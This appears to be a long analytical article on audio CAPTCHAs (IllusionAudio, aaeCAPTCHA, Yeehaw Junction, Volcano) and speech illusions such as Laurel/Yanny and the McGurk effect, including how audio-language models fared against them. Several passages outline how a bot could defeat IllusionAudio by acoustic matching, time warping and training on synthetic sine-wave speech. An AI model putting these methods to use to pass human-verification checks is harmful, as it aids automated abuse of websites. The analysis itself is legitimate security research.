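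The results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. On Character, with a plain request, Qwen2-Audio passed 87% of the time, while the other two audio-language models passed 17%. Asking Qwen-Audio-Chat to reason step by step raised its pass rate from 23% to 63% on Math and from 13% to 47% on Arkose Labs. SeaLLMs-Audio rarely passed Arkose Labs, so testing that model alone would have made the CAPTCHA look nearly secure.

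Some of the low scores probably reflect a poor attack rather than a strong CAPTCHA. The recognisers combined with GPT-4o passed only 13% to 23% of the Math challenges. GPT-4o can add small numbers, so either the transcripts were wrong or something went wrong between the transcript and the final answer. This also matters for IllusionAudio because its security claim rests on the same ten attacks.

### Why zero is a strange score

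All ten attacks failed on all 30 IllusionAudio challenges. With so few challenges, a solver that sometimes passes could still score zero. If its true pass rate is p, the probability of 30 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^30

This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so a solver that passes almost one challenge in ten could have produced the result. A bot with that success rate could still register accounts, but more slowly.

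All ten attacks failed the same 30 challenges. A site has to worry about the best solver rather than the average one, and pooling the results into 300 failures adds little evidence about how well the best solver would do on new challenges.

The solvers' failure to pass even once by luck is harder to explain. Ding and colleagues don't give the number of options. With four options and one right answer, a solver choosing at random would pass 25% of the time, and its chance of failing 30 times in a row would be about 1 in 5,600. Even with ten options, that chance would be only 4%. The interface also allows questions with several right answers, which are harder to guess. But if a solver had to pick the exact set from four options, there would be 15 possible answers, and random guessing should still have produced about 20 passes in 300 tries.

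So the solvers were almost certainly not choosing at random. Many of their answers may have been invalid. ACEval extracts the answer from the model's response, so a model that described whistling without naming an option would fail. The recognisers were especially unsuited to the task because a transcript of sine-wave speech may be blank or invented, which would leave GPT-4o with nothing to compare.

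The solvers may also have given valid answers that were systematically wrong. When the clean clip is among the options, it is the closest possible match to the reference, so a model that picks the most similar sound will fail. Several of the same researchers had used a decoy before, in *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), a visual CAPTCHA. GPT-4o and Gemini always chose the decoy, while 20 of 23 people passed on their first attempt. The clean clip can't fully explain the IllusionAudio result, because it appears in only some challenges.

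An attacker could easily fix both problems by making the bot always choose a valid option and rule out any that a recogniser transcribes as fluent speech, because the right answer is always a sine-wave clip. If each question has a single right answer, a program that picked options at random would probably have done better than all ten attacks.

Ding and colleagues attribute the models' score of zero to the sine-wave speech itself, which lacks the acoustic features that models rely on. But they report no control experiment that uses the same task with ordinary speech in all the options. If the models passed that control and failed the real test, the sine-wave speech would be the likely cause. Without the control, the format of the task could be responsible for some or all of the failures.

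IllusionAudio asks the user to compare a reference with several other clips, and this part of the task may favour people whatever the clips contain. *SonicBench* (2026) tested 36 systems on 12 physical properties of sound, asking them either to judge a single sound or to compare two. On nearly every property, people were at least as accurate when comparing two sounds as when judging one. The systems' average scores on the two kinds of task were almost the same.

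The audio-language models were also small and old. Qwen-Audio dates from 2023 and Qwen2-Audio from 2024. Bao and colleagues used Qwen2-Audio again in November 2026, on a different kind of CAPTCHA, and it failed every challenge in one of their two tests however they prompted it. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a newer model, passed up to 19% of the same challenges. A score of zero from Qwen2-Audio is therefore weak evidence of how the models available to an attacker by the end of 2026 would perform.

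### Did people understand the speech?

The human result is better supported than the machine result. Ding and colleagues recruited 63 volunteers, of whom 36 were visually impaired and more than 80% were over 40. This is a much better sample for an audio CAPTCHA than the usual group of students. Each volunteer solved 12 challenges drawn from IllusionAudio and the seven older designs. Three listeners were planned for each challenge, which implies about 90 trials of IllusionAudio, and the volunteers passed all of them at the first attempt. If the trials were independent, the true human pass rate is very likely above 96%.

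But the conditions were favourable. The researchers recruited volunteers through video calls, gave them a training session and watched them during the experiment. Someone trying to post a comment from a noisy train may do worse. The researchers counted attempts but did not measure how long they took, which matters because a user has to play the reference and every option before answering. The clips are short, so a challenge with four options would need only about 10 seconds of listening, plus any replays.

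Ding and colleagues then removed the clean reference and played only the sine-wave speech. Nobody succeeded within two attempts, and 97% needed more than three. These percentages fit 30 challenges (29 of 30 is 96.7%) better than 63 people, so they probably again describe the slowest listener on each challenge, and some individuals may have done better. Still, the results are far below a perfect score.

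The researchers attribute this difference to priming, which is plausible given how strong the effect is in other experiments. But without the reference, participants also had nothing to match and presumably had to identify the words from the tones alone, which is much harder. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from priming and how much from the easier task.

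It does show that people could not readily understand these clips unaided. This is surprising, because *Rapid Enhancement of Subcortical Neural Responses to Sine-Wave Speech* describes listeners as reaching high comprehension after minimal instruction or training. Clips of at most 2 seconds contain few words, so listeners have little context for working out unclear ones. The automatic conversion may also have been worse than the hand-corrected replicas that psychologists use, and the downsampling may have degraded the clips further.

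Ding and colleagues write that the signals "remain intelligible to humans", but their evidence supports this only for people who have just heard the answer. People did very badly without that help, and machines scored zero with it. The experiment gives no evidence that people can understand these clips on their own while machines cannot. Earlier research does make such a gap likely for better sine-wave speech and recognisers trained only on ordinary recordings.

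A person could even pass without hearing any words in the tones. If the right option comes from the same recording as the reference, the two have the same rhythm, pauses and pattern of loud and quiet syllables. A listener who treated the clips as tunes might match them well enough, and so might someone who did not know the language.

The choice of question can greatly change the apparent result. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied distorted voice commands that people could not transcribe. The same people could still tell the commands from closely matched non-speech sounds, and could even solve simple sums posed in the distorted speech. Failing to transcribe the commands therefore did not mean that they had heard nothing meaningful. With IllusionAudio, the risk is overestimating comprehension, because passing a matching test does not mean that people understood the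 sentence.

A further test could settle this by recording the reference in a different voice and at a different speed, and including other sentences of similar length and rhythm among the options. Only the words would then connect the reference to the right answer, so people who still passed at the first attempt would have to be recognising words. This version would also be a better CAPTCHA, because it would be harder to solve by simple acoustic matching.

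### A program that only compared loudness

Ding and colleagues did try one solver that had no knowledge of speech. It used the root mean square of the waveform, a standard measure of a sound's average level:

RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N)

Here x₁ to x_N are the samples of the clip. Before the researchers added downsampling, this solver passed 100% of the challenges. They don't give its exact rule, but it presumably chose the option whose level, or pattern of levels, was closest to the reference's. The sine-wave conversion preserves the rise and fall in loudness, so the right answer would be the closest match.

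Downsampling the clips cut the solver's score from 100% to zero. This is odd, because ordinary downsampling hardly changes the average level of a sound whose energy lies at low frequencies. Even if downsampling did hide the cue, the solver should still have passed occasionally by guessing. Perhaps the solver compared levels sample by sample, and the downsampled clips no longer lined up with the reference. In that case, converting all the clips to the same sampling rate would probably make the attack work again.

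The other ten attacks scored zero with or without downsampling, so the only benefit Ding and colleagues measured was that it stopped this one simple program. They conclude that downsampling is essential for removing loudness cues, but it could easily leave other cues, such as the timing of syllables and the movement of the tones.

An attacker could use those cues without transcribing anything. A bot could convert the clean reference into sine-wave speech with a public script and remove any ordinary speech from the options. It could then align each remaining clip with its own sine-wave version and choose the clip whose tones move most similarly. Engineers have long done this kind of alignment with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one recording to fit another. Random downsampling would be a minor obstacle, since the bot could downsample its own version by the same range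 of factors.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack. It would probably work well if the right option and the reference come from the same recording, and the way IllusionAudio generates its clips suggests that they do. The attack would be harder if they came from different recordings of the same sentence, but the same words should still produce more similar tones than different words.

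### Solvers trained on sine-wave speech

Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who can collect challenges from the website and knows roughly how the CAPTCHA works, but who uses existing models as they are. They exclude an adaptive attacker who trains a model further on sine-wave speech. They acknowledge this limitation and expect that such training could start an arms race.

It is a large omission, because sine-wave training data is easy to make and Barker and Cooke's recogniser already learned from it in 1996. A solver for IllusionAudio also has an easier task than that recogniser had, because it can transcribe the clean reference to get the text it has to find. Even a recogniser that recognised only half the words could usually pick the right clip out of four, if the sentences were different enough.

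Whispered speech, like sine-wave speech, lacks the buzz of the vocal cords, so it gives an idea of how much training a modern model might need. In *Leveraging Self-Supervised Models for Automatic Whispered Speech Recognition* (2024), researchers fine-tuned the WavLM model on 17 hours of whispered and normal speech from Singaporean speakers and 3 hours of normal speech from Irish speakers. It clearly outperformed OpenAI's Whisper, which had no such training.

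The comparison favors the fine-tuned model, because it had learned the speakers' accents as well as the whispering. Sine-wave speech is also further from normal speech than a whisper is. But 20 hours is very little training data. An attacker would need about 36,000 two-second clips to get the same amount of sine-wave speech, and text-to-speech software could generate them without human recordings.

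Models may get somewhat better at recognizing sine-wave speech without training on sine-wave recordings. The joint model of Alavilli and colleagues was trained on ordinary recordings of 200 speakers, yet it made fewer errors on sine-wave speech than Whisper did. Its error rate may still have been too high to break a CAPTCHA that requires a transcript, but IllusionAudio only requires a choice, which may be possible with less accurate recognition.

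Research on other CAPTCHAs shows why it is not enough to test a CAPTCHA with models that were not trained on it. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) collected 18 categories of CAPTCHA from 2,095 websites and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on synthetic examples. The model outperformed the best closed commercial models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a separate solver for each type of CAPTCHA in its benchmark. IllusionAudio needs a similar test, with a solver trained on thousands of its own challenges.

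As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of IllusionAudio or an attack on it. Bao and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code was not public and they considered it difficult to reproduce faithfully. The claimed 0% machine pass rate has therefore gone almost a year without an independent test.

Ding and colleagues suggest three defences against trained solvers. A site could keep changing the settings of the sine-wave conversion, but an attacker could train on the whole range of settings. The site could also combine sine-wave speech with other illusions, so that an attacker has to solve several problems. Each added illusion might make the test harder for people too, though. Finally, the site could check how the user behaves as well as what they answer. This could stop some bots that solve the audio perfectly, but it would work just as well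 with any other CAPTCHA.

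## CAPTCHAs built from attacks on speech recognisers

IllusionAudio depends on a kind of sound that existing models had not learned. Several earlier CAPTCHAs instead used sounds designed to make speech recognisers fail. In the original tests, recognisers rarely solved these CAPTCHAs, while people seemed able to solve them. When Bao and colleagues retested four such designs in 2026, the best audio-language models passed each one more often than people did.

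Designers built these CAPTCHAs because speech recognisers could solve existing audio ones. *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) cites an attack that solved 85% of Google's audio challenges by sending them to online speech-to-text services. By then, security researchers had also found many ways to make those services mistranscribe recordings that people could still follow, and a CAPTCHA designer could use the same attacks as a defence.

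### Perturbations computed for one recogniser

aaeCAPTCHA plays a sentence of 6 to 12 words from an audiobook, and the user types it. Before that, software adds an adversarial perturbation to the recording. It starts with no change (δ = 0) and repeats one step 50 times:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

L measures how badly a recogniser does on the correct sentence, and its gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each sample of the waveform would make the recogniser do worse. Each step moves every sample by α = 40 in the direction that increases L, and the clip function keeps each sample's total change within ε = 350. This limit is about 1% of the maximum sample value in these recordings, which is about 32,768. The perturbation is audible, although the speech has about 39 times as much energy.

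Hossen and Hei computed the perturbations for DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, which then transcribed none of the 500 sentences perfectly. Other open-source recognisers transcribed at most 4.4% perfectly. Commercial services did better. Google's transcribed 17.6% of the sentences perfectly and got about two-thirds of the words right. The pass rates are therefore low largely because a single wrong word fails the whole sentence.

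An attacker who knows the design can get higher scores. Rounding the samples to coarser values raised Google's score to 23.4%. Training on perturbed recordings raised the score of the best open-source recogniser, Jasper, from 4.4% to 34.8%. Hossen and Hei describe most of the attacks they tried as ineffective or easy to circumvent, but a bot with Jasper's score needs about three attempts to pass. The site could compute new perturbations against the retrained recogniser, and the attacker could then train on those.

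### Yeehaw Junction

In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues (2023) doubted that perturbations of this kind would work on a recogniser the designer had never seen. They reviewed 20 published attacks and tested three. Two of the three attacks computed perturbations for DeepSpeech, and other recognisers often transcribed the altered audio as text that sounded like the original. If "one two three" comes out as "Juan too tree", a bot can easily recover the digits.

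The third attack, called Kenansville, worked much better on unfamiliar recognisers. It splits a recording into its frequency components and sets the weak ones to zero. Listeners hardly miss them, but recognisers have not learned to deal with the empty frequencies, which natural recordings don't have. An attacker can undo much of the effect by filling the gaps with faint noise. Kenansville withstands this only if it removes so much that the speech becomes very hard to follow.

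Yeehaw Junction, the researchers' own design, has three steps. It first removes the weak components, as Kenansville does. It then clips the strong ones, reducing every component above a second threshold to that threshold. This flattens the formants but leaves them at the same frequencies, so people should still recognise the vowels. Finally, it adds noise, so an attacker gains little by adding more. The software searches for the mildest clipping that makes a chosen recogniser return no text. A wrong transcript would be less safe, because a bot could learn to reverse a regular error such as "crown" for "two".

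Clips built to silence Microsoft's recogniser carried over best to other services. They also silenced IBM's 97% of the time, Google's 93% and Wit.ai's 81%. Abdullah and colleagues took the worst of these figures and calculated the chance of transcribing a CAPTCHA of six words or characters:

(1 − 0.81)^6 ≈ 0.00005

They give this as 4 in 100,000. The figure is calculated from single words and assumes that a recogniser's success on one word is independent of its success on the next. In practice, a recogniser that gets one word right despite a clip's distortion will often get the others right too. The figure also covers only services that nobody had adapted to the task.

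In a more relevant attack from the same paper, the researchers trained a small network on 72,800 distorted clips. At the mildest distortion setting, it identified about 51% of clips, so it would solve a six-clip CAPTCHA just under 2% of the time (0.51^6). That is around 400 times the headline figure and above the 1% at which the researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken. Stronger distortion reduced the CAPTCHA success rate to about 0.5%. However, the network was weak, since it identified only 85% of clean clips.

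Abdullah and colleagues tested whether people could understand the result with 201 online workers. Each transcribed one phrase of three or four words from Yeehaw Junction, one from Google's reCAPTCHA and one from a version of Kenansville strong enough to survive added noise. The researchers counted how many words a listener would have to change, add or delete to correct the transcript. The average was 1.21 for Yeehaw Junction, 1.50 for reCAPTCHA and 3.09 for Kenansville, which more than half of the listeners left blank. So Yeehaw Junction was somewhat easier to understand than a CAPTCHA already in wide use. But the study used only four clips of each kind, and the paper doesn't report how many people got a whole phrase right.

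### Volcano

*AdvCAPTCHA* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) aims to mislead the recogniser into a specific wrong answer. Its Volcano design joins two recordings for each of six digits. For example, the first might be a spoken "three", from which software removes weak components until a recogniser returns nothing but a person can still make it out. The second might be a clean "five", with the volume turned down until people can barely hear it but a recogniser still transcribes it. A person should then type 3 and a bot 5.

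A user passes with any three of the six digits right. For a recogniser that gets each digit wrong with probability e, the chance of passing is

P = Σ C(6, k) × (1 − e)^k × e^(6 − k), summed from k = 3 to k = 6

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k digits out of six. In tests from May 2021, Lee and colleagues combined five commercial recognisers by majority vote. The combination got 95% of Volcano's digits wrong, which gives a pass rate of 0.22%. Its pass rate on an ordinary CAPTCHA with background noise was 70%. Typing random digits would pass Volcano about 1.6% of the time, so the quiet digits made the recognisers worse than guessing. Recognisers that the researchers trained on about an hour of Volcano recordings reached 5.6%.

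The quiet digits can also expose a bot. If a site flags any failed attempt that includes at least four of them, it should catch the combined recognisers almost 99% of the time. It would also have flagged about 5% of the human attempts. People are unlikely to type four quiet digits by chance, so some must have heard them, perhaps because they had turned up the volume.

In a study of 121 sighted people, about 91% of attempts passed, although only 25% had all six digits right. Participants got roughly three quarters of the individual digits right. They disliked the test, rating it 2.1 out of 5, and some called the noise "ear-piercing". Eleven people with visual impairments passed more often, at 97%, but took about 33 seconds on average and rated the test 1.9.

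### Real words among nonsense

An older design relied on the listener's knowledge of the language instead of distortion. In *Toward Improved Audio CAPTCHAs Based on Auditory Perception and Language Understanding*, Meutzner, Gupta and colleagues (2016) blamed severe distortion for the low human pass rates of most audio CAPTCHAs. One of their schemes plays real words mixed with speech-like nonsense, and the user reports only the real words. A speaker of the language can tell the two apart, but a recogniser of that time might transcribe the nonsense as words too.

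Hendrik Meutzner told Ruhr-Universität Bochum that attackers could easily train recognisers on common audio CAPTCHAs because the CAPTCHAs repeated very similar sounds and speech patterns. This design could at least avoid that weakness, because nonsense is easy to vary.

### The retest in 2026

All four designs targeted the speech recognisers of their time. Bao and colleagues rebuilt them, along with five other older CAPTCHAs, and generated 100 challenges of each. They tested seven audio-language models, prompting or combining them in eight ways, but did not train any model on the challenges. Fifty native English speakers also tried one challenge of every kind.

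| Design | What the user types | Human pass rate | Highest machine pass rate | People who replayed the audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeehaw Junction | Distorted words or characters | 24% | At least 45% | 74% |
| Volcano | Six digits | 6% | At least 45% | 66% |
| aaeCAPTCHA | A sentence | 12% | At least 45% | 68% |
| Meutzner and colleagues | The real words among nonsense | 38% | 62% | 50% |

The best attacks on the nine older CAPTCHAs passed 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the CAPTCHA. A site that used any of the four in the table would therefore let through a bot using the best attack more often than it would a person.

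The human pass rates are imprecise because only 50 people took the test. Three people passed Volcano, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 16%. For Yeehaw Junction, the range is about 14% to 37%. Even a 37% pass rate would be far too low for a website.

### Why people did so much worse than before

Scoring probably explains a large part of the difference for Volcano. Bao and colleagues don't say whether they kept the rule that three correct digits are enough. If they required all six, the fair comparison is between their 6% and the original study's 25%, not its 91%, which leaves a much smaller gap. If they accepted three, the results differ so much that the two studies' recordings can hardly have sounded alike.

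Long answers make aaeCAPTCHA harder to pass. A listener who gets each word right 79% of the time, independently of the others, will type a nine-word sentence perfectly only 12% of the time. So the people in the retest may have understood most of what they heard. Hossen and Hei reported only a "moderate usability cost" compared with normal audio CAPTCHAs, but typing a whole sentence without an error is already hard.

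Scoring and length are weaker explanations for Yeehaw Junction. Transcripts in the original study averaged 1.21 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.69. The phrases had at most four words, and if nobody made more than four errors, that spread requires more than half of the transcripts to have been perfect and most of the others to have been almost entirely wrong. This suggests a human pass rate of over 50% for short phrases, at least twice what Bao and colleagues found. The four original clips may have been unusually clear, and the researchers also avoided characters that sound alike, such as "m" and "n".

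The people who ran the retest were also presenting CAPTCHAs of their own, which look better if the older ones look worse. They could have rebuilt the competing designs badly without meaning to, because each design depends on thresholds that somebody has to choose. Yeehaw Junction's software, for example, keeps increasing the distortion until a recogniser returns nothing. It would have to add more distortion to defeat a better recogniser than those of 2022, so even a faithful reproduction of the method would produce clips that people find harder to understand than the originals.

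The wrong amount of distortion is unlikely to explain everything, though, because it would have made the task either hard for both people and machines or easy for both. The models' success shows that the rebuilt recordings still contained most of the information needed to answer.

The participants were not careless, since the same 50 people passed 96% of the challenges in which they counted sounds of a given category, such as bird calls. They also tried two CAPTCHAs, designed by Valerie Fanelle and colleagues, that ask users to transcribe spoken letters and digits. They passed 94% of the challenges that left two seconds between characters and 18% of those without the pauses. The speed of a test, and how much the user has to remember at once, can therefore make a large difference. Lee and colleagues already left 1.25 seconds between Volcano's digits, so speed is a less likely explanation for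 Volcano's results.

Some of the difference is probably because the distorted audio really was hard to understand. About 70% of people replayed the three distorted designs, compared with 18% for a spoken sum, and they rated all three below 2 out of 5 for satisfaction. People in the original Volcano study had similar complaints, and its lenient pass mark hid how often they misheard a digit.

### Distortion that stops machines also stops people

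The original papers show this difficulty. Hossen and Hei found that commercial services could solve over 20% of the sentences with weaker perturbations, so they chose stronger ones, which somewhat reduced sound quality. Abdullah and colleagues got the best protection from clips that made Microsoft's recogniser output no text, but these clips also had the lowest quality.

Lee and colleagues tested three designs on the same people and found that the more secure designs were less pleasant to use. Devil, which adds a quiet computed background noise, was the most pleasant, with a rating of 3.4 out of 5, but the combined recognisers passed it 93% of the time. Kenan, based on the Kenansville attack, was rated 3.0 and had a machine pass rate of 32%. Volcano was rated 2.1 and had a machine pass rate of 0.22%.

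Volcano also seemed to avoid a loss of accuracy, but only because its users could pass with half of the digits wrong. This leniency is safe while recognisers get nearly every digit wrong, but a model that gets 40% of digits right passes about 46% of the time. Requiring all six digits would cut that to 0.4%, but three quarters of the people in the original study would then have failed.

Adversarial perturbations can avoid the problem when the designer knows which network the attacker will use. They exploit that network's particular weaknesses, which people don't share, so a small change is enough to stop it. But the attacker chooses the network, often after the designer has finished, so the change has to work on systems that nobody has tested. To do that reliably, it has to damage the features of speech that every good recogniser uses, many of which people also need.

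Meutzner and colleagues' design was less exposed to this because solving it required knowing which sounds were words. It had the highest human pass rate of the four in the retest, although people liked it least, rating it 1.5 out of 5. It also did best against models given only the challenge and its instructions, which passed at most 27% of the time. Explaining how the CAPTCHA worked raised this to 56%, and providing one solved example raised it to 62%.

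## Speech that people hear in more than one way

Some recordings sound clear to nearly everyone, but listeners disagree about which word they contain. In the best-known example, a short clip that spread on social media in May 2018, some people heard "Laurel" and others heard "Yanny". *Factors affecting the percept of Yanny v. Laurel (or mixed)* (Leemann, Jeszenszky and colleagues, 2022) traces the clip to Katie Hetzel, a high-school student who looked up "laurel" on vocabulary.com, saved the recording, and heard "Yanny" when she replayed it.

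### Two ways to count the formants

The speaker on the website said "laurel". The high frequencies later became unusually strong, perhaps because somebody played the word over loudspeakers and re-recorded it. The clip resembles "Laurel" below about 1,000 Hz and "Yanny" above that, according to an analysis by the psycholinguist Hans Rutger Bosker in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Laurel or Yanny?* (2018).

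*Revisiting Laurel vs. Yanny* (Choi, Gnanateja and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong resonance that falls from 3,000 Hz to below 2,000 Hz. Listeners who take it for the third formant hear "Laurel", while those who take it for the second hear "Yanny". *Immediate ambiguity resolution in speech perception based on prior acoustic experience* (Gwilliams and Wallisch, 2020) adds that the first two formants of "Laurel" lie very close together. If they are weak, a listener may merge them into one and take the third formant for the second.

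Bosker tested the explanation by changing the balance between high and low frequencies. According to his demonstration page, also called *Laurel or Yanny?*, he strengthened the frequencies on one side of 1,000 Hz and weakened those on the other in steps of 6 dB. The largest change was 18 dB each way, or about eightfold in sound pressure. Most of his more than 550 listeners reported "Laurel" when the high frequencies were weak and "Yanny" when they were strong.

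Gwilliams and Wallisch got a similar result from about 7,200 people. Almost 90% heard "Laurel" after the researchers filtered out the high frequencies, but only around 30% did after they filtered out the low ones. Their filters divided the clip at 4,250 Hz, well above the disputed resonance. Either the filters also weakened lower frequencies somewhat, or the highest part of the clip also affects which word people hear.

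Nearly everyone can hear both "laurel" and "yanny" if the clip changes enough. *Beyond Laurel/Yanny* (Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant, 2021) points out that people switch from confidently hearing one word to confidently hearing the other, with hardly any uncertainty in between. The original clip is close to the point where many people switch.

### Why people disagree

The share of listeners who hear "Laurel" or "Yanny" varies a lot between studies. Leemann and colleagues cite an experiment by Bosker in which 60% heard "Laurel" and 30% "Yanny". Among their own 974 Swiss German listeners, 62% heard "Yanny", 26% "Laurel" and 11% something mixed. The two groups probably differed in language, age and equipment, so there is no single human answer to what the clip says.

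Studies disagree about how equipment affects what people hear. In an online experiment with 598 people, Choi and colleagues found that people were more likely to hear "Laurel" through headphones or earbuds than through computer speakers. Gwilliams and Wallisch found that speakers made "Laurel" more likely, but they grouped all speakers together, from hi-fi systems with strong bass to laptops with very little. Weak bass should make "Yanny" more likely, and 76% of the Swiss laptop users did hear it, compared with 56% of those with Android phones. But phones usually have even less bass than laptops, so weak bass can't be the whole explanation.

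Older people were more likely to hear "Laurel" in both of the online studies. Gwilliams and Wallisch found that the likelihood rose steadily with age between 17 and 46, and attribute this to the loss of high-frequency hearing. This explanation is only partly convincing, because hearing loss in people's twenties and thirties usually affects frequencies far above 3,000 Hz. In the Swiss study, the older group (mean age 70) heard "Yanny" less often than the younger group, but gave more mixed answers, not more "Laurel" ones.

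Experience may also matter. Gwilliams and Wallisch found that people tended to hear the word closer to their own name, so a Lauren was more likely to hear "Laurel" and a Jenny to hear "Yanny". This was the largest effect apart from filtering. However, participants judged the similarity themselves, and the word they had just heard could have influenced them.

Bosker also changed people's answers without altering the clip, by playing a spoken telephone number, 496-0356, immediately before it. People reported "Yanny" slightly more often when he removed the high frequencies from the number, and "Laurel" more often when he removed the low ones. The usual explanation is a contrast effect, in which hearing becomes less sensitive to the frequencies it has just received and the others stand out. *Putting Laurel and Yanny in context* (Bosker, 2018) describes this as the first evidence that the same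 listener could hear either word.

The early stages of hearing may not differ much between people who hear different words. Choi and colleagues recorded brain responses that follow a sound's waveform in 32 young adults, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The disagreement could therefore arise later, when the brain assigns the resonances to formants, although such a small sample could easily miss a modest difference. Pressnitzer, Graves and colleagues (2018), in *Auditory Perception*, describe hearing as inference from ambiguous information and say that people often don't notice the ambiguity. That would explain why so many listeners could not believe that anyone heard the other word.

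### Making more clips like it

Guan and Valiant (2019) tried to produce the effect deliberately in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*. They searched 5,000 words for the 50 whose balance of high and low frequencies was closest to that of "Laurel". They synthesised each word with Google's text-to-speech service, filtered it and slowed it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. They then listened to all 50 and played the five most promising to 15 people aged 22 to 33.

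When "worlds" was slowed by a factor of 1.5, five people heard "worlds", four heard "yikes" or "yites", and six heard "nights" or "lights". Guan and Valiant write in their general description that they damped the low frequencies of this clip, but in the sentence about "worlds" they write that they damped the high ones. The first is more likely, since weakening the low frequencies also turns "Laurel" into "Yanny".

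With 15 listeners, the true share who would hear "worlds" could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Some of the other clips may just have been unclear, since people guessing at bad audio would also give scattered answers. For example, only two people heard "prologue" correctly, while six heard something like "kayak" and three something like "turnip" or "tarzan".

Chandra and colleagues ran a much larger search. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce the spectrogram of a spoken word to 512 numbers. As a clip c slows from normal speed to 0.6 times normal speed, these numbers trace a path. The researchers scored each clip by the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

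S(c) = ∫ ‖dE(c, r)/dr‖ dr / ‖E(c, 0.6) − E(c, 1.0)‖

Here r is the playback rate, E(c, r) is the list of 512 numbers at that rate, and the integral covers all rates between 1.0 and 0.6. A winding path gets a high score. The researchers hoped that a high score would accompany a large change in what people heard, and the two were positively correlated for 24 of the 29 words they eventually examined.

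Chandra and colleagues then drew 200 clips from the 10,000 most common English words, spoken by 16 synthetic voices, favouring clips with high scores. In the first round, 574 native English speakers typed what they heard, giving about 72 answers per clip. Eleven of the 200 words were convincingly heard in two ways. After correcting for how they chose the clips, the researchers estimated that at least 2% of common words would be heard in two ways in at least one of the voices. The true figure could be higher, because they followed up only the most promising clips.

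The share of listeners who reported each word changed considerably with speed:

| Synthesised word | What listeners reported | 0.9 times speed | 0.75 times speed | 0.6 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurel | "laurel", "moral" and similar | 86% | 64% | 19% |
| Laurel | "manly", "merry" and similar | 0% | 3% | 35% |
| Settle | "settle" | 65% | 25% | 33% |
| Settle | "civil" | 32% | 64% | 48% |
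| Bologna | "bologna" and similar | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Bologna | "morning" or "good morning" | 3% | 28% | 77% |

Most listeners heard the slowest version of "bologna" as "morning", a word the synthesiser had not spoken. That makes it the most interesting version for anyone who wants people and machines to disagree, though a speech recogniser might also output "morning". Neither research group tested its clips on a speech recogniser, but Kim and colleagues have since tested audio-language models on a range of illusions that use only sound.

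### Lips that change a syllable

A video can change what people hear without any change to the sound. In the usual demonstration, a recording of "ba" accompanies a video of someone saying "ga", and many people hear "da". This is called the McGurk effect. Harry McGurk and John MacDonald described it in 1976, after a technician dubbed the wrong syllable onto a video for them.

A speaker has to close the lips to say "b", but the video shows them open. The sound doesn't fit "g" well either, so "da" is a reasonable compromise between the sound and the video. Lip movements normally help people understand speech, particularly in noise, and the illusion depends on this. It usually persists when people know about the trick but disappears if they look away. The strength of the effect varies between people and languages.

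Guan and Valiant studied how much of ordinary speech can sound different when the video doesn't match the audio. They first tested pairs of sounds and lip movements on ten people, and found ten consonants that could be misheard when the lip movements didn't match. Vowels were much less affected. They then sampled 200 words from novels, in proportion to how often each occurs, and found that 147 contained at least one of these consonants. They dubbed the correct sound of each of the 147 words onto a video of the speaker saying an altered version.

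Twenty people each watched half of the videos and listened to the other half of the words without video. They misheard 24.8% of the words with the misleading video and 10.0% without it. For 17% of the 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points. Only about 10 people watched each video, though, so four extra mistakes were enough to include a word in that 17%.

Guan and Valiant chose about 30 sentences from *Little Women* that they expected viewers to mishear, made misleading videos for them, and showed the videos to online workers. Viewers got 32.8% of these sentences wrong, compared with 13.4% when the video matched the audio. Some errors changed the meaning. Viewers heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates", and "I'll tell you some day" as "I'll tell you Sunday".

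The video increased errors by more than 10 percentage points for 23 sentences. Guan and Valiant report this as 11.5% of 200 sampled sentences, but elsewhere they give the sample size as 300, which would make it just under 8%. Both figures are probably underestimates for this speaker, since they didn't try to alter most of the sentences. Video of another speaker might cause more or fewer errors.

### Networks that combine sound and lips

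Some speech recognisers also use video of the speaker's mouth, so they could show the same effect. *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect* (Grasse and Tata, 2024) tested two existing networks, Deep AVSR and AV-HuBERT, and a smaller one built for the study. The tests used nine combinations of real words. In one, the sound was "bat", the video showed "vet", and the expected fusion was "vat". A network's answer was whichever of the three words had the internal representation closest to that of the mismatched clip.

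All the networks sometimes gave the fused word. Deep AVSR and Grasse and Tata's own network had learned only from matching sound and video, so nobody had trained them to produce the illusion. This is less clear for AV-HuBERT, because its training replaces parts of the video with pieces from other recordings.

Adding noise to the training audio made every network choose the fused or the visual word more often. This makes sense, because a network that learns from clean speech has little need for the lips. Grasse and Tata then varied the noise for their own network, using the signal-to-noise ratio:

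SNR = 10 × log10(speech energy / noise energy)

The video's influence grew until the ratio reached −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the energy of the speech. At −10 dB and −15 dB, the network always followed the sound, though it still identified over 95% of matching clips. The researchers could not explain this reversal. They suggest that loud noise in early childhood might also prevent people from learning to combine sound and vision, but one small network is very weak evidence for that.

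The comparison with people has a more basic problem. Grasse and Tata report that 14 students chose the fused word more often than any network did. But according to their figures, the students also chose it 74.4% of the time when they heard the sound with a blank screen, and chose the spoken word only 25.1% of the time. If those numbers are correct, most of the students' fused answers may have had nothing to do with the video. If the researchers accidentally swapped the two percentages, the students still chose the fused word about a quarter of the time without any video.

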